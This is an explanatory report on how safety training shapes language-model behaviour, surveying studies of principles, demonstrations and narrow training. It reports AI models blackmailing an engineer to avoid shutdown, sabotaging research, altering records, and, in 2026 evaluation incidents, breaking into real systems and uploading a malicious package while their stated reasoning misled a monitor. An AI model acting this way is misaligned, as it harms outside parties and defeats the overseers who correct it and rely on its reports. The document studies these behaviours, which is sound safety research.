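In 2025, Anthropic tested models on simulated dilemmas that left them no ethical way to achieve their goals. The models consistently chose to cause harm rather than fail, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. When an ethical option was available, they tended to choose it. Anthropic knew of no cases of this harmful behavior in real use.

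Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this behavior in Anthropic's Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of the models' harmlessness training consisted of chats in which they had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that where safety training leaves a gap, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AIs that misbehave. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of its good behavior therefore depended on the name, which is irrelevant to whether sabotage is wrong.

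### Teaching principles

Nobody can list every dangerous situation, so developers have tried to teach models the principles behind good behavior. Hu and colleagues' rule-following fine-tuning did something similar for addition, but it put the rule in the prompt. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that trains the model to recall the rule. OpenAI first puts the relevant safety policy in the prompt and has a reasoning model write a chain of thought that refers to it. It then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the rest. During later reinforcement learning, another model with access to the policy scores the answers.

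OpenAI argues that a model trained only on labeled examples has to infer the policy behind them, which takes many examples and leaves the policy's boundaries unclear. Its o1 model, which was trained on the text of the policy, was better than GPT-4o and other models at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI also reports strong generalization to unfamiliar safety situations. However, o1 reasons before it answers and the models it was compared with did not, so the results do not show how much the policy text contributed. In OpenAI's main example, o1 decodes a request written in a shift cipher, checks it against the policy and refuses, but the cipher uses the common key 13, and an uncommon key would have been a harder test.

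Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between giving a model clear rules and cultivating good judgment, and Anthropic mostly chose judgment. When it announced the document, Anthropic argued that a model can handle new situations well only if it understands why people want it to behave in certain ways and can apply broad principles. In the terms this report uses for arithmetic, those principles would be the general rule, while many specific rules would be closer to special-purpose heuristics. Anthropic also accepts that specific rules can make a model more predictable, and the constitution keeps some absolute prohibitions.

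Outside researchers divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 rules and found that newer models trained on it broke these rules much less often than older ones, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026). Newer models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence that the constitution caused the improvement.

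### Demonstrations and explanations

Kutasov and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets, then measured how often each one misbehaved in three simulated dilemmas where it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

One dataset contained about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI always resisted the temptation. For another, Kutasov and colleagues generated the answers with extra instructions about ethics in the prompt, then deleted them before training. In these answers, the AI still resisted every time but more often explained its decision in terms of ethics and values. In a third, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

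| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

The difference between 15% and 3% is good evidence that reasons matter, because the AI made the right choice in every example in both datasets. But the extra instructions could also have improved the answers in other ways. The last row shows that the advice format was not enough by itself. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and most of the benefit disappeared without this step.

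Training on similar dilemmas reduced misbehavior in the three tests but not in a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. One would expect this from a patch, although the two models also differ in other ways.

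Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In smaller models, the benefits of such training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less often, so they had probably not just memorized the text. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

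All three tests were simulations that Anthropic already knew about. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic explored new simulated workplaces and found other misbehavior, such as altering records and hiding a code change. Near-zero blackmail rates are therefore limited evidence about other kinds of harm.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a language model on one narrow task can change its behavior on other tasks, which suggests that its behavior is not only a collection of separate fixes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions. This *emergent misalignment* was strongest in GPT-4o and a large Qwen coding model. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on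 flawed code that had an educational purpose.

That last result suggests that security flaws alone do not cause the effect. A model may instead learn from the examples what sort of assistant it is. That would affect its answers on any topic, which would explain how examples can change behavior in situations they do not resemble.

Good behavior can spread as well. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health than a model that received the same amount of ordinary training. On one of these, which tested whether the model avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks, the score rose from 14% to 40%. The model did significantly worse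 on one evaluation.

Extra practice with difficult conversations does not seem to be the cause. In a separate experiment with conversations from many fields, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that rewarding good behavior significantly improved results on 7 of 10 evaluations, whereas rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations improved none.

The researchers also trained models to give bad medical advice. A model without the earlier training in good behavior then scored 35 points lower (out of 100) on a health benchmark and 36 points lower on a general test of misalignment. A model with that training scored 31 points lower on the health benchmark but only 8 points lower on the general test. So bad behavior need not spread far beyond the area in which a model learned it. However, the first model had not gone through any reinforcement learning, so other kinds of training might offer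 the same protection.

These results count against the view that behavior is only a set of patches, but they do not show that it follows from one general rule. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared results on many alignment evaluations across OpenAI models and found an average correlation of 0.11, which is more than chance would produce but still makes a good result on one evaluation weak evidence of a good result on another. The connections that spread good behavior can also spread harm from a narrow mistake in training.

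### Real systems taken for simulations

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find information hidden on a fictional company's systems. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic initially considered the incidents closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the simulation. After examining the first three incidents in more depth, Anthropic revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

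In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. It usually described what it saw as part of the simulation, and it treated even the security scanners that installed its package as part of the exercise.

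An internal research model spent a long time investigating whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that the internet was a complete replica. It interpreted 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw each piece alone interpreted 66% that way. The model later recognized the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model backed off in only 5.5% of runs.

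Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that a company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's and it was reachable from the test network. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also assumed that an outside organization's system belonged to the exercise.

### A missing rule, a misapplied rule or a heuristic

The models seem to have had a rule against attacking outsiders. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident and stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who had authorized access to the company's system, it always conceded that it did not have permission. But the models lacked the habit of checking. In replays of key moments, Opus 4.7 questioned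 its permission only 1.5% of the time.

Opus 4.7 comes closest to misapplying a rule. It responded to evidence about permission but did not look for any. In unmodified replays, it interacted with the real company's system 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, with nearly all of those interactions limited to reading, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

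A heuristic learned in simulations better explains Mythos 5's behavior. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so "this is probably simulated" is often correct. Anthropic thinks this may bias its models toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that it was in a simulation. This became less common as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded it overall.

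But a mistaken belief does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. In replays, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. Acknowledgments that the target might be real rose from 11% to 88% of replays, but the model still continued in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. The simulation heuristic also cannot explain the Opus 4.6 incident, because that model never described its surroundings as simulated.

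A habit of persisting with the assigned task, which is useful whenever the task has a legitimate solution, better explains all four incidents. Anthropic tested this by reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. The research model gave up every time when Anthropic offered it a way to end the task without penalty soon after its target went offline. Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but the quit command did not work.

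The rare case was a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution, a combination Anthropic had never tested its models on. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. Most of those runs probably offered no similar opportunity, so the search does not show how often models fail in such situations.

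Training on impossible tasks may help. Anthropic built some training environments in which the task had no legitimate solution and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It left them out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from an intermediate checkpoint with more of these environments. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the resulting model averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the checkpoint. The tests used different scenarios from the training, so the improvement was more than a patch for particular tasks, but they were also simulations.

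In new tests modeled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The tests cannot show whether a model would recognize a real system or wrongly conclude that it was simulated. Forecasts of rare failures are similarly limited when the test situations differ from real ones.

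### Where the analogy with arithmetic breaks down

A researcher who oversamples additions with long carries can label them all correctly because each has one correct answer, but there is no such answer key for good behavior. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting training examples with the model that Anthropic normally used to score answers, and this worked even less well than the plain demonstrations that left misbehavior at 15%. They believe the scoring model had a poor sense of how an AI should behave in these dilemmas. The right amount of persistence is also a matter of judgment, because a model that gives up too easily is less useful.

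An agent's own actions also affect how often it encounters rare cases, whereas an addition network has no influence over which sums it receives. A more persistent agent will encounter more situations that its training did not cover. The runs in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the models reached outside systems because they kept looking for another way to finish.

Large language models also start with much more knowledge than a small network that learns addition from scratch. Safety training does not have to teach such a model what blackmail is, which may be why three million tokens of advice had such a large effect. In this respect, it resembles the Waterbirds experiments, where a network already contained the information it needed and retraining its last layer was enough. But the language model has also learned patterns from stories about AIs that deceive people, and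 safety training has to determine which patterns it follows.

A model can also know the right action without taking it. In arithmetic, probes can find a carry in a network's activations even when there is little evidence that the network uses it. This is more troubling in an agent that can find arguments for not acting on what it knows. Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, and in 225 of 300 answers it said it would not. In 210 of those 225 cases, it continued the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

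This complicates the case for teaching reasons, which depends on a model's principles guiding its actions. During the incident, Mythos 5 seems to have used its stated reasoning partly to justify a course it had already chosen. That reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when given the reasoning and about 50% without it.
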